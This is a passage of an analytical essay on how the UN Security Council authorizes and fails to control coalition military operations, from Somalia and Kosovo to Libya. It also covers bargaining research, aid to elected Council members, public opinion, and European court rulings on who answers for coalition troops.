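By late 1992 war and famine had killed hundreds of thousands of Somalis, and militias were looting the food aid. The United States offered a large force, but only under its own command. The Council accepted unanimously on 3 December. To keep some oversight, it appointed a commission of its own members to report on the operation and invited the Secretary-General to place a small UN liaison staff at the coalition's headquarters.

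The Council had authorized the coalition to create a "secure environment" for relief, but the UN and the US government soon disagreed about what that required. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali wanted the coalition to disarm the militias and deploy throughout the country before UN troops took over. The US government thought its job was to get food through in the worst-hit areas, mostly in the south. The text could support either interpretation, but the United States, as the lead state, commanded the troops, so its narrower interpretation prevailed.

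In May 1993 the United States handed over its operation in Somalia to a UN force that was weaker but had a more ambitious mandate. In October Somali militiamen killed eighteen US soldiers in Mogadishu. Many Americans blamed the UN, although the soldiers were under US command. Vinuesa writes that the UN mission's failure made the Council more careful about giving coalitions broad powers.

Haiti's army overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. On 31 July 1994 the Council voted 12 to 0, with Brazil and China abstaining, to authorize a coalition to restore him. This time the Council said it would itself decide when a UN mission should take over, after hearing from the coalition and the Secretary-General. It also sent UN observers to monitor the coalition.

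US troops landed on 19 September, after former president Jimmy Carter had persuaded the military rulers to leave. The UN Security Council received a first report dated 26 September, the seven-day deadline, and a second dated 10 October. Haiti's restored government backed the transfer to the UN when the Council met on 30 January 1995, and the transfer took place two months later. It put the operation under UN command, but an American general led the new force and the United States supplied over a third of its soldiers.

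### Opposite defaults in Bosnia and Kosovo

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1031 in December 1995, just after Bosnia's warring parties had signed a peace agreement and consented to a NATO-led mission that could use force against any of them. The Council tied the mandate to the agreement's military annexes, which set out the parties' obligations. It also ended the earlier authorizations for air operations over Bosnia from the day NATO took over, whereas in Iraq it had left the old authorization in place alongside the ceasefire terms.

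The Council decided to review the Bosnian authorization within a year, "with a view to terminating" it, and to vote on whether it should continue. NATO stayed much longer, and the European Union took over in 2004, but the Council had to vote regularly to renew the force's authorization.

In June 1999, after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's authorization, Resolution 1244 authorized an international force in Kosovo for an initial twelve months. The mandate would then continue unless the Council decided otherwise, instead of expiring unless renewed. NATO governments no longer had to win Russian and Chinese consent every year, and the United States, Britain or France could use the reverse veto to block any resolution ending the mandate.

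### What a lawful delegation requires

Lawyers had begun to ask how much of its power the Council could lawfully hand over. Dan Sarooshi in 1999, Niels Blokker in 2000 and Erika de Wet in 2004 gave three of the most influential answers. They start from the Charter, in which states gave the Council primary responsibility for peace, and conclude that the Council may let others exercise its military powers but may not give up responsibility for how they do so.

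The Council must therefore state a clear purpose, so that coalition members cannot choose their own war aims. It must supervise the operation, which requires regular reports. It must also be able to change or end the mandate, which the reverse veto makes difficult when there is no end date.

The European Court of Human Rights adopted much of this reasoning in *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany and Norway* (2007), a decision about the force in Kosovo. The judges concluded that the Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and delegated only operational command, because it had given explicit authorization in advance, defined the mandate precisely enough and required reports. They acknowledged that one veto could stop the Council from ending the mandate, but did not think this alone meant the Council had given up ultimate control.

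That conclusion is hard to accept, because a body that needs the lead states' permission to stop an operation does not have ultimate control over it, no matter how many reports it receives.

Messineo (2011), in *Things Could Only Get Better*, objects to Sarooshi's theory on the related ground that the Council may not have kept control even if it has a duty to do so. Messineo also considers the theory somewhat removed from practice. The four conditions are therefore better understood as a test of whether a mandate is well made than as settled law, and no court has struck down an authorization for failing them.

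The Bosnia mandate came closest to meeting all four, with a detailed purpose, monthly reports and a planned vote on whether to continue. The Haiti mandate met the first three reasonably well, and the Council reserved the decision to end the coalition's mission, but the United States could have vetoed that decision. The Somalia mandate had the same weakness and a vaguer purpose.

The East Timor mandate had a broad purpose, restoring "peace and security", and no end date. But Australia, the lead state, had no veto and so could not block a resolution ending the mandate. The Libyan mandate had a narrower purpose than Resolution 678 and more detailed reporting rules. But three of the states that would lead the bombing had vetoes, so any of them could block a resolution ending the operation.

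### A coalition that handed over: East Timor

The people of East Timor voted for independence from Indonesia on 30 August 1999, in a ballot the UN organized. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then burned much of the territory, killed more than a thousand people and drove most of the population from their homes. Under heavy pressure from Washington and international lenders, Indonesia's president agreed on 12 September to accept foreign troops.

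Three days later, the Council adopted *Security Council resolution 1264 (1999) on the situation in East Timor*, which gave the coalition three tasks: to restore peace and security, to protect and support the UN mission already there, and to help relief work as far as its capabilities allowed. The participating states would pay for the force, with help from a trust fund. The Council reaffirmed Indonesia's sovereignty and expected the force to coordinate closely with the Indonesian government. It also asked the Secretary-General to start planning a UN replacement at once.

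Australian troops landed on 20 September. By late October, according to Inter Press Service, sixteen nations had joined the force, which had more than 7,000 troops. Many militiamen had fled into Indonesian West Timor and could attack from there, which gave the coalition a reason to widen the war. It patrolled the border but did not invade. In October Australian troops and Indonesian police exchanged fire near the border after a disagreement about where it ran, and officers from the two sides settled the matter by talking.

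The coalition's replacement was ready quickly. The Secretary-General reported on his plans on 4 October, less than three weeks after the authorization. According to the United Nations record, the Council met to discuss them on 25 October, and that day it created a UN administration with its own peacekeepers. The coalition transferred its duties to them in stages and finished in February 2000, five months after landing. A Filipino general took command, although many Australian soldiers stayed on in UN uniform.

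The mandate helped keep the coalition within its limits by providing for a successor from the start. Australia also had strong reasons to respect those limits. A war with Indonesia, its largest neighbor, would have been a disaster, and Australia was paying heavily for the operation and wanted to share the burden. It also didn't need to overthrow anyone, since the East Timorese had already voted and Indonesia had agreed to let the force in. In Libya, by contrast, the coalition was bombing a government that had never consented, and openly hoped that government would fall.

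### Libya: ten votes and an occupation ban

An uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, began in February 2011. By mid-March his army was approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and he had said he would show its defenders no mercy. The Arab League had asked the Council for a no-fly zone. Britain, France and Lebanon drafted a resolution, and the United States pressed for one that would also allow attacks on Gaddafi's ground forces.

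The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011) records the vote on 17 March as 10 to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed if South Africa and Nigeria had also abstained.

In paragraph 4 of Resolution 1973 the Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect "civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack". Only states that had notified the Secretary-General could act, alone or through regional organizations. The Council ruled out "a foreign occupation force of any form on any part of Libyan territory". In other paragraphs it demanded an immediate ceasefire, called for political reforms and banned flights over Libya.

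Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the measures, how, or with what limits. China also said its questions had gone unanswered, but it did not block the draft because it valued the requests of Arab and African states. India objected that the Council had very little clear information. Brazil feared the intervention could do "more harm than good" to the civilians it was meant to protect. The US ambassador, Susan Rice, said the Council's purpose was to protect civilians and that Libyans should decide their country's future.

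These doubts did not lead the critics to insist on an end date. Supporters said Benghazi might have only hours left, so a long negotiation could have looked like permission for a massacre. The supporters also needed the resolution. President Barack Obama did not ask Congress to authorize the operation, and *Presidential War Powers as an Interactive Dynamic* says he emphasized the Council's approval instead. Two years later, when he considered bombing Syria without a Council resolution, he decided at the last minute to go to Congress. Russia and China therefore had leverage over the US government, but little time to use it.

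### From protecting Benghazi to Gaddafi's fall

French, British and US forces began bombing on 19 March and stopped Gaddafi's army outside Benghazi. Almost nobody disputes that this fell within the mandate. NATO took command of the whole operation at the end of the month and then attacked Gaddafi's forces around other towns, along with headquarters and communications sites in the capital, Tripoli.

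On 28 March Obama said that widening the military mission to include regime change would be a mistake. In a joint newspaper article in mid-April, Obama, the British prime minister David Cameron and the French president Nicolas Sarkozy still said that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force. But they added that it was "impossible to imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power", and that NATO would have to continue its operations for as long as he remained.

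They argued that the two aims could not be separated. Gaddafi's army was the main threat to civilians, and he had announced ceasefires and then kept attacking. If NATO stopped while he still commanded an army, he could punish the towns that had risen against him. They therefore considered his command posts lawful targets and thought his defeat might be the only lasting protection for civilians. That December, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon agreed that NATO had stayed within the mandate.

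In April, an African Union delegation led by the South African president, Jacob Zuma, proposed a ceasefire and talks, and Gaddafi accepted. The rebels refused because the plan left him in power. His acceptance may well have been insincere, but the Council had demanded a ceasefire in the first paragraph of the resolution. NATO kept bombing Gaddafi's forces and did not make its support for the rebels conditional on talks.

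The occupation ban did not keep all foreign soldiers out. Britain, France and Italy sent military advisers, and Qatar later acknowledged that it had hundreds of troops alongside the rebels. None of these forces occupied territory, so they probably complied with the wording of the ban. France also dropped weapons to rebels in the western mountains despite the UN arms embargo. It relied on the word "notwithstanding" in paragraph 4, which allowed protective measures despite the embargo. Russia called the deliveries a gross violation.

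After Tripoli fell in August, NATO's defense of its campaign became much harder to sustain, because the rebels were now besieging Gaddafi's last strongholds. In his hometown, Sirte, rebel shelling was itself endangering civilians while NATO aircraft attacked the defenders. On 20 October, NATO aircraft struck a convoy leaving the city. Gaddafi was in it, and rebels captured and killed him. NATO said it had not known he was there.

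The aims of the intervention in Libya changed, even if the spring bombing was lawful. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the intervention had "drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change" by the summer of 2011.

NATO faced little formal accountability for its bombing of Libya. Messineo notes that in August 2011 Gaddafi's government asked the UN to investigate alleged civilian deaths. An inquiry for the UN Human Rights Council later found that NATO had tried hard to avoid such deaths, but confirmed that its strikes had killed 60 civilians. The inquiry could recommend further investigation but not order compensation.

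### The objections and Brazil's proposal

South Africa's complaint carried more weight because the country had voted for the resolution. In June 2011 Zuma told his parliament that others were abusing it for regime change, political assassinations and foreign military occupation. He was right about regime change but exaggerated in claiming occupation. China's ambassador had warned in May against attempts at regime change in the name of protecting civilians. Within days of the vote, Russian Prime Minister Vladimir Putin had compared the resolution to a medieval call for a crusade.

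On 4 October Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters. Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained. Churkin told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. The draft did not authorize force, and Russia had other reasons to protect Syria, an ally that hosted a Russian naval base. Libya was probably not the only cause of the veto, but stretching the mandate there had made the veto easier to defend.

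Brazil proposed a remedy rather than a ban on intervention. In 2005 governments had endorsed the "responsibility to protect", under which other states should act through the UN when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. President Dilma Rousseff told the General Assembly in September 2011 that the world heard too little about acting responsibly while protecting people. In November Brazil circulated a paper on "responsibility while protecting".

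In the paper, Brazil asked governments to exhaust peaceful means before using force and to use force only with UN authorization. It said each mandate should set legal, operational and time limits, and that military action must not cause more harm than it was meant to prevent. Brazil also wanted better procedures for the Council to monitor how states interpreted its resolutions and to hold those states to account.

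Western governments objected mainly to the fixed sequence, in which force could come only after every peaceful option had failed, because a city like Benghazi might fall in the meantime. Brazil softened that demand in 2012, but it had no firm alliance behind the idea and soon stopped promoting it. The monitoring proposal was more useful because it would have given the Council regular occasions to ask whether bombing Sirte still protected civilians. Even so, the Council could not have stopped the bombing if Britain, France or the United States objected.

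### Which limits changed conduct

Reporting duties seem to have constrained coalitions the least. According to Vinuesa, once the Council has authorized a coalition, its effective control is usually limited to requesting "more or less periodical reports". Coalitions sent these reports, sometimes exactly on time. But in Libya, critics of the operation received information for seven months without getting a vote on whether it should continue.

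The occupation ban had more effect, since NATO never sent an army into Libya, but it mostly confirmed a choice NATO governments had already made. After Iraq and Afghanistan, they had little desire for another ground war. The ban also made NATO's bombing campaign more dependent on the rebels, the only large ground force on its side. When the rebels won, no outside force was available to keep order among the militias.

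UN officials had the most control over a coalition in Bosnia before the peace agreement. In Resolution 836 of 1993, the Council allowed air strikes to support peacekeepers around six "safe areas", in close coordination with the Secretary-General and the UN force. In practice, the UN and NATO each had to approve a strike, an arrangement called the "dual key". UN officials often refused, partly because Serb forces could take peacekeepers hostage. In July 1995 they held back air support as Bosnian Serb troops closed in on the safe area of Srebrenica, and no bombs fell until the day the troops captured it. The troops then murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

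After Srebrenica, Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali gave the UN key, the power to approve or block NATO air strikes, to a general in the field. NATO began a much larger bombing campaign at the end of August. Russia complained that the campaign went beyond the mandate, but Boutros-Ghali supported it. The dual key shows that a written limit can bind a powerful alliance, and that this can be dangerous when the officials who must approve strikes are afraid to do so.

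End dates interfered less with daily operations. In June 1994 the Council authorized a French-led force in Rwanda for two months, and France left on schedule although many governments and aid agencies wanted it to stay. The end date did not limit what the troops did while they were there, and critics accused France of letting organizers of the genocide escape through its zone.

In Bosnia, the renewal votes gave leverage to whichever permanent member was most willing to let the operation lapse. In June 2002 that was the United States, which vetoed a renewal and then used a short extension to win its peacekeepers a year's exemption from the new International Criminal Court. In 2021 Russia got all mention of Bosnia's international overseer removed from the renewal text. A sunset clause therefore restrains a lead state only if the other members want something better than the end of the mission.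 Sunset clauses have remained popular. The Council's 2025 mandate for Gaza expires on 31 December 2027, and JURIST's *A Veto You Can’t See* (2026) urges elected members to insist on sunset clauses in similar mandates.

An end date would probably have mattered most in Libya. NATO governments approved the operation for 90 days at a time and renewed it in June and September, so each ally had a regular chance to object. Council members had no such chance because the Council's authorization had no end date. If it had also run for 90 days, Russia or China could have demanded serious ceasefire talks in June as a condition of renewal. They could also have ended the protection of rebel towns while Gaddafi still had an army. The Council unanimously ended the authorization on 31 October, after Gaddafi had died and NATO had chosen that date for its own withdrawal.

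## What research since 2001 finds about great-power influence

Russia and China could have vetoed the Libyan operation but abstained, as China had over Kuwait. The United States has worked hard to collect Council votes for wars it had the forces to fight without the Council's approval. Since about 2001, political scientists and economists have tried to explain both choices using bargaining models, aid records and opinion surveys.

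### Bargaining with a state that can leave

In 2001 the political scientist Erik Voeten published an article on "outside options" in the Security Council. An outside option is what a negotiator can do if the talks fail. Very few of the Council's fifteen voting members can fight a distant war without its approval, and Voeten argued that their ability to do so affects what the other members will agree to.

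Suppose the scale runs from 0, doing nothing, to 10, a full-scale war, and the status quo is 0. A hesitant permanent member wants a response of 2, perhaps an embargo enforced by a few warships, while the strong state wants 10. Each government prefers outcomes closer to the one it wants.

If the strong state cannot act without the Council, the veto holder compares every proposal with 0. Its ideal is 2, so a mandate of 4 is as far from its ideal as 0 is. It will therefore accept anything up to 4 and veto anything higher.

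Now suppose the strong state can fight alone, but would lose allies, money and goodwill worth 4 points to it. Acting alone gets it 10 minus 4, or 6 points, so it refuses any mandate below 6. A veto would now lead to an outcome of 10 instead of 0. An outcome of 10 is 8 points from the veto holder's ideal, while a mandate of 6 is only 4 points away, so the veto holder lets the resolution pass.

A veto holder may accept a mandate it likes less than inaction if a veto would no longer prevent action. An abstention, or even a vote in favor, is therefore poor evidence that a government approves of a war.

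| Cost to the strong state of acting alone | Outcome after a veto | Mandates both sides would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10 | 8 to 10 |
| 4 points | 10 | 6 to 10 |
| 7 points | 10 | 3 to 10 |
| More than 10 points | 0, because the threat is empty | Up to 4 |

These numbers give only a range, and the final mandate also depends on who drafts the text and who is in more of a hurry. The lower end of the range falls as acting alone becomes harder for the strong state, so governments that want a tighter mandate can help the veto holder by refusing that state bases, troops or money.

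*All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013), a Good Authority blog post, applies Voeten's argument to Syria. President Obama had threatened air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and on 14 September Russia agreed to a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Two weeks later the Council unanimously required Syria to give them up, but did not authorize force. The threat seems to have shifted Russia's position somewhat, though it was weak because Obama had asked Congress for permission and looked likely to lose the vote.

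This example assumes that the two governments know each other's preferences and costs, in which case they would always find a mandate that both preferred to unilateral war. They did not find one before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A veto holder may misjudge how much the strong state minds acting alone, or may gain more at home by refusing. No one can measure these preferences in points, and it is easy to pick numbers after a vote that fit almost any result.

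### Where the cost of acting alone comes from

The numerical example assumes that a powerful state loses something by acting alone. *Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson's 2006 article on international organizations, tries to explain that loss. When a powerful state prepares to attack another, other governments cannot tell how far it intends to go and may withhold cooperation, sometimes on unrelated matters. They cannot rely on a promise of restraint, because a state that intended none could make the same promise.

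A state that goes through the Council gives up some freedom of action, has to bargain with the other members, loses time and exposes its later conduct to closer scrutiny. A government with large hidden ambitions would not want to accept these burdens, so one that does looks less dangerous.

Thompson thinks the Council's approval also helps foreign leaders with their own voters. Most people don't study a distant crisis closely, so they look for shortcuts to judge it, and they can learn more from agreement among governments with different interests than from agreement among close allies. In January 2003 two-thirds of Canadians told pollsters that they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

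His main case is the war over Kuwait. By November 1990, Canada, the Soviet Union, and every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain would support an attack only with the Council's approval. Egypt and Turkey urged Baker to seek resolutions that would protect them from opposition at home. Bush's adviser Brent Scowcroft later wrote that the UN could provide "a cloak of acceptability" for American efforts.

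The United States accepted delays and compromises to get this approval. It let ships through the embargo for weeks while it waited for Resolution 665, which the Soviet Union held up for at least ten days. US diplomats had wanted to allow "minimum use of force", a phrase open to almost any interpretation, but accepted stricter wording. The Soviet government asked for a deadline of 31 January in Resolution 678 and settled for 15 January, a French compromise. Thompson adds that the delay gave Iraq's army time to dig in.

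One war cannot establish a general rule, and Thompson acknowledges that nobody can observe a government's intentions directly or confirm that others received the signal. He relies on Bush's decision not to march to Baghdad, but Bush also had practical reasons for that decision. The signal was weak, because a government with much larger aims could have accepted a mandate as open as Resolution 678.

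Voeten argued instead in 2005 that governments value the Council's authorization as a political pact among the elites of the strongest states. He doubted that they value the Council as a neutral judge or a legal authority, since its members openly bargain over their own interests. In his account, an authorization reassures other governments that the great powers will not clash over the war and that the state fighting it still accepts some limits. If that state fights without authorization, the others have a clear occasion to withhold their cooperation together.

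The two accounts overlap, but they differ on what would destroy the Council's value. If Thompson is right, approval should reassure people less when the members are all friends of the strong state or have sold it their votes. The pact Voeten describes can survive much vote trading, as long as the powers that could cause trouble have agreed.

Cleveland puts more weight on what governments have come to expect of each other. He compared more than 150 uses of military force between 1946 and 2011 and found that states asked for international authorization more often after 1989. In his account, the United States set a precedent by asking for authorization over Kuwait, and other governments then expected it to ask again. He sees the objections to the 1998 bombing of Iraq, for which President Clinton had not sought authorization, as a sign that this expectation had taken hold.

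The timing fits the other explanations equally well. Thompson counts more than two hundred Chapter VII resolutions from 1990 to 2004, compared with seven during the Cold War. But the end of the Cold War made a Soviet veto less likely and removed the danger that the Soviet Union would fight back. That made it easier for the United States to act alone, and in Voeten's model, veto holders are more willing to compromise when it is easier to act without them.

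### Aid to elected members

The ten elected members have no veto, so a strong state has little obvious reason to pay for their votes. On one index of voting power, each elected member holds less than 0.2 percent of the power in the Council, compared with 19.6 percent for each permanent member. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, cite these figures as a reason to doubt that anyone would bribe elected members, then look for evidence of such payments.

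The two economists studied US aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001. They compared each country's aid while it was on the Council with its aid in other years, adjusting for worldwide changes and regional trends. Elected members cannot serve two terms in a row, so a country has to leave after two years regardless of its relations with the United States.

On average, a country received 59 percent more US aid while it sat on the Security Council. The estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that chance would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten if membership made no difference. Sorting the years by how often the New York Times mentioned the Council made the pattern clearer. Members received essentially nothing extra in the quietest third of years and nearly 170 percent more in the busiest third. For a typical developing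 country, the extra aid came to about $16 million a year on average and about $45 million in the busiest years.

Countries campaign for seats years in advance and can hardly predict which crises will arise, so they are unlikely to have timed their terms to coincide with the important years. Aid also rose in the year a country won election and returned to roughly its old level once the country left the Council. If aid had risen because donors noticed a poor country's needs while it was on the Council, it should have stayed higher for longer.

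UN aid to members also rose in important years, chiefly through the children's fund UNICEF, which has always had an American director. UNICEF's aid to members rose by 63 percent in those years.

The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. When Kuziemko and Werker left out the years in which a country received no US aid, the increase in important years fell to about 40 percent. The effect remained when they left out 1990 and 1991, so the war over Kuwait was not its only cause.

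The researchers could not test whether the money changed any votes, because nobody can observe how a member would have voted without it and sponsors usually know the count before they ask for a vote.

*Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) covers 36,550 Security Council votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions from 1946 to 2015. Permanent members vetoed 230 of these proposals, and only 41 failed for lack of votes, which suggests that sponsors count their likely votes before proposing a resolution.

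Elected members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year received about 42 percent more US aid than they would have received off the Council. Their loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank each rose by about 51 percent. Members that disagreed with the United States even once received no significant increase, although for World Bank loans the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

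Governments friendly to the United States received more direct US aid, while politically distant ones received more from the IMF and the World Bank. The United States has a great deal of influence in both institutions, but American voters are less likely to notice it there. Dreher and colleagues call this explanation the "dirty-work" hypothesis.

Not all of their examples are convincing. They say Washington favored Ecuador through the World Bank, whose lending to the country rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990. But Ecuador's two-year Council term began only in January 1991, and it then abstained on Resolution 687, the main ceasefire text.

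Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that something else could explain both the votes and the money, such as a new government that wanted better relations with Washington. The link remained after they allowed for how closely each country voted with the United States in the General Assembly, which makes such an explanation less likely. Still, the money may have rewarded votes that Washington would have won anyway, just as Yemen lost aid as punishment for a vote it had already cast. Their data end ten years before the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, so Washington may now have less to offer.

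Dreher and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Mikulaschek in which unanimous resolutions raised American support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. A president who wants that extra support has a reason to pay for votes beyond the nine that a resolution needs, even the last of the Council's fifteen.

### What the public makes of approval

American presidents often become more popular when a military crisis begins. In *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, Chapman and Reiter measured these increases during international military disputes from 1945 to 2001. The president's approval rating rose by up to 9 points more when the Council supported the use of force than when it did not.

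The researchers controlled for many other differences between the crises, but they could not assign the Council's support at random. The Council is most likely to support action against an obvious aggressor, as in Korea and Kuwait, and Americans might have rallied behind the president in those cases without its support. Approval ratings also measure how people feel about the president, who can become more popular even if people have doubts about the war.

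Experiments avoid the problem of selection because the researcher randomly chooses which respondents read that the Council approved. In *Social Cues*, Chu (2025) ran surveys and survey experiments about humanitarian interventions in the United States, Japan and Egypt, and a survey of British members of parliament. NATO's endorsement made Americans more willing to support an intervention, and once NATO had approved, the Council's approval added little. When the Council had approved first, NATO's endorsement still raised support.

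Japanese respondents reacted in much the same way, although Japan is not in NATO. Egyptians paid little attention to the Council or NATO and responded more to the Arab League. The British parliamentarians preferred an intervention approved by NATO but not the Council to the reverse.

Chu concludes that people follow the institutions of groups they identify with, which for citizens of democracies means NATO. His results are hard to reconcile with Thompson's expectation that an organization of like-minded states would demand fewer concessions but also reassure fewer people. They are equally hard to reconcile with the view that the public mainly cares about legality, since only the Council could have made these interventions lawful. If Chu is right, a US president with NATO's support already has most of the public support that institutional approval can bring, and so has less to lose by bypassing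 the Council.

Chu also cites an experiment in which a government won support abroad just by asking for the Council's approval, even though some permanent members refused to give it. A strong state might therefore gain foreign support by going to the Council, without accepting any limits on what it does.

People may react differently to a real war than to an imaginary crisis they read about, and Chu's results may not apply to wars fought for other reasons, such as disarming a state. Most researchers have surveyed the general public. Busby, Kafura and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* that researchers had paid little attention to the people who make foreign policy or shape the debate about it. Chu's survey of parliamentarians only partly fills that gap, because British legislators do not decide whether the United States goes to war.

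Smeltz, Kafura and El Baz (2026) were surveying 1,018 Americans for *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran* when the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026 without the Council's authorization. The researchers asked whose approval the president should have before using force to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities.

| Approval from | Necessary | Preferable but not necessary |
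|---|---|---|
| Congress | 56% | 26% |
| Allies in the Middle East | 41% | 42% |
| Allies in Europe | 39% | 41% |
| UN Security Council | 38% | 37% |

Support for air strikes on the nuclear facilities was 49 percent among people who answered before the attack and 50 percent among those who answered after it. The lack of a rally fits Chapman and Reiter's result but is weak evidence for it, because the later group answered within two days of the first strikes. Smeltz and colleagues also suggest other reasons for it, including early news of casualties and the administration's inconsistent explanations.

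Americans also disagree along party lines about how much to defer to the UN. *Americans Support Working Through United Nations* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2025) reports a July 2025 survey in which 66 percent said the United States should be more willing to make decisions within the UN, even if it sometimes had to accept a policy that was not its first choice. Among Democrats, 83 percent agreed, compared with 44 percent of Republicans. A Republican president would therefore probably lose less support among his own voters by bypassing the Council than a Democratic president would.

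### Restraint or cover

In Voeten's model, the same resolution can support both the defenders' argument that needing the Council's approval restrains strong states and the critics' argument that approval lends respectability to what those states would have done anyway. The veto holder accepts a war it did not want, and in return the strong state accepts 6 instead of 10.

The best evidence of restraint comes from the period before a vote, when the United States made concessions over Kuwait. None of these researchers measured whether approval changed how a coalition fought afterward. In Korea, Kuwait and Libya, the lead states made most decisions about the fighting themselves, which suggests that the Council's bargaining power drops sharply once it has voted.

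It is harder to detect when the Council restrains a powerful state than when it gives one political cover. A government that drops a plan for war because it cannot get nine votes may leave no draft resolution behind, and Dreher and colleagues could count only proposals that reached a vote. The available statistics therefore probably understate how often the Council restrains powerful states.

Critics have to show that the strong state would have fought without approval. The United States did so over Kosovo in 1999, in Iraq in 2003 and against Iran in 2026, but these cases do not prove that it would have done so in 1990, when it needed Saudi bases and nearly all its partners insisted on a resolution. The Council seems to restrain a strong state only about as much as that state needs other governments. Over Kuwait, the United States needed them enough to accept a few weeks' delay and some changes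 of wording, but not an end date.

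## Court rulings since 2007 on who answers for coalition forces

The Security Council has little control over a coalition after authorizing it, so some people injured or imprisoned by coalition troops have gone to court. They cannot sue the UN in national courts unless it waives its immunity under a 1946 convention. A government that sent troops may also argue that its soldiers were acting for the UN. If the judges agree, the claim fails without a ruling on whether the soldiers acted lawfully.

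The same convention requires the UN to offer other ways of settling private claims, but the immunity holds even where it has not done so. Relatives of the men and boys murdered at Srebrenica sued the UN in the Netherlands. The Dutch Supreme Court dismissed the claim in 2012, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the dismissal a year later. The European Court can hear complaints only against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The UN and NATO have not joined, so a complaint about an authorized force may fail solely because the court attributes the force's conduct to one of them.

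### Bomblets and a detention in Kosovo

In June 1999 the Council authorized KFOR, a NATO-led force, to keep order in Kosovo, and set up a separate UN administration to govern the territory. The European Court of Human Rights considered two complaints about the force and the administration in *Agim Behrami and Bekir Behrami v France* (2007).

On 11 March 2000 eight boys were playing in the hills near Mitrovica, in the French-led sector. They found unexploded bomblets from cluster bombs that NATO had dropped the year before, and one of them threw a bomblet in the air. It killed Gadaf Behrami and blinded his younger brother. A French officer accepted that KFOR had known about the bomblets for months but had not made them a high priority. France's claims office rejected the father's claim, saying that mine clearance had been the UN's job since July 1999. The UN told the judges that it could not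 be responsible for leaving the bomblets there because KFOR had never told it where they were.

The other complaint came from Ruzhdi Saramati, whom KFOR suspected of involvement with armed groups on the Macedonian border. UN police arrested him in July 2001 on the orders of KFOR's commander, a Norwegian officer. The commander and his French successor detained him for about six months. When his lawyers asked the trial court to release him, it answered that KFOR alone was responsible for holding him.

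The judges applied the test of "ultimate authority and control" and found that the Council had kept such authority and control over KFOR. They traced a chain of command from the Council through NATO to KFOR's commander, and saw no evidence that France or Norway had given orders about Saramati. His detention therefore counted as an act of the UN. The failure to clear the bomblets did too, because the UN administration had taken over supervision of mine clearance. The court dismissed both complaints without deciding whether anyone had violated the claimants' rights.

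The chain of command was weakest at the top, between the Security Council and NATO's governing body. An agreement on Russian troops in KFOR described that link as "Consultation/Interaction" rather than command.

### Effective control

The International Law Commission, a body of 34 experts elected by the General Assembly, had meanwhile been working on another test. It published a draft in 2004 and adopted the final version in 2011 as Article 7 of its articles on the responsibility of international organizations. Under this test, when a state places troops at an organization's disposal, their actions count as the organization's own if the organization "exercises effective control over that conduct".

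The commission explained in its commentary that the article covers soldiers who still belong partly to their own state. UN peacekeepers are the usual example, since their governments keep the power to discipline and prosecute them. The commission treated control over each act as a question of fact. The UN may therefore answer for a patrol that its commander ordered, while a government answers for what the same soldiers did on its instructions. In 2011 the commission added that operational control seems more significant than ultimate control, because a body with only ultimate control hardly takes part in the act. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often cite them.

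The UN did not exercise effective control over Saramati's detention. KFOR's commander ordered it, and he answered to NATO. Under the effective control test, the detention was probably NATO's act, unless Norway or France had instructed the commander. Saramati might still have lost in Strasbourg, because NATO, like the UN, is not a party to the Convention. The choice of test mattered more for prisoners whom a national army held under its own rules, as in two later cases from Iraq and Afghanistan.

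| Detention | Who decided on it | Ultimate authority and control | Effective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saramati, Kosovo, 2001–2002 | KFOR's commander, under NATO | The UN | Probably NATO |
| Al-Jedda, Iraq, 2004–2007 | British officers | The UN, in the British government's view; the Strasbourg court disagreed | The United Kingdom |
| Mohammed, Afghanistan, 2010 | British officers and ministers | The United Kingdom, because the multinational command had not approved it | The United Kingdom |

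### Why the Kosovo ruling alarmed critics

Under the Kosovo ruling, a government could choose the commander and write the rules for its prisons, yet the UN would be held responsible for an act in which it had no part. Because the UN could not be sued, nobody would pay compensation. Within months the Strasbourg court dismissed claims against Greece and Germany on the same ground, over land and an apartment that their KFOR contingents had occupied. The UN did not accept this responsibility. In June 2008 the Secretary-General wrote that the UN's responsibility in Kosovo extended only as far as its effective operational control.

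Governments defended the result by warning that liability would deter states from sending troops. Norway, Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom made this argument to the European Court of Human Rights, and Poland predicted a "devastating effect". They also pointed out that European soldiers often serve beside troops whose governments have not joined the Convention, so one commander might have to apply different rules to different contingents.

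The fear that states will withhold troops is reasonable in principle, because the UN cannot oblige any state to supply them. But Britain had sent a large force to Iraq while accepting in its own courts that the Convention protected prisoners in its military jails there, and it argued otherwise only after the Kosovo ruling. Mixed forces do pose a problem, though governments could reduce it by agreeing in advance who holds prisoners and under which rules.

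### Al-Jedda: the argument fails in Iraq

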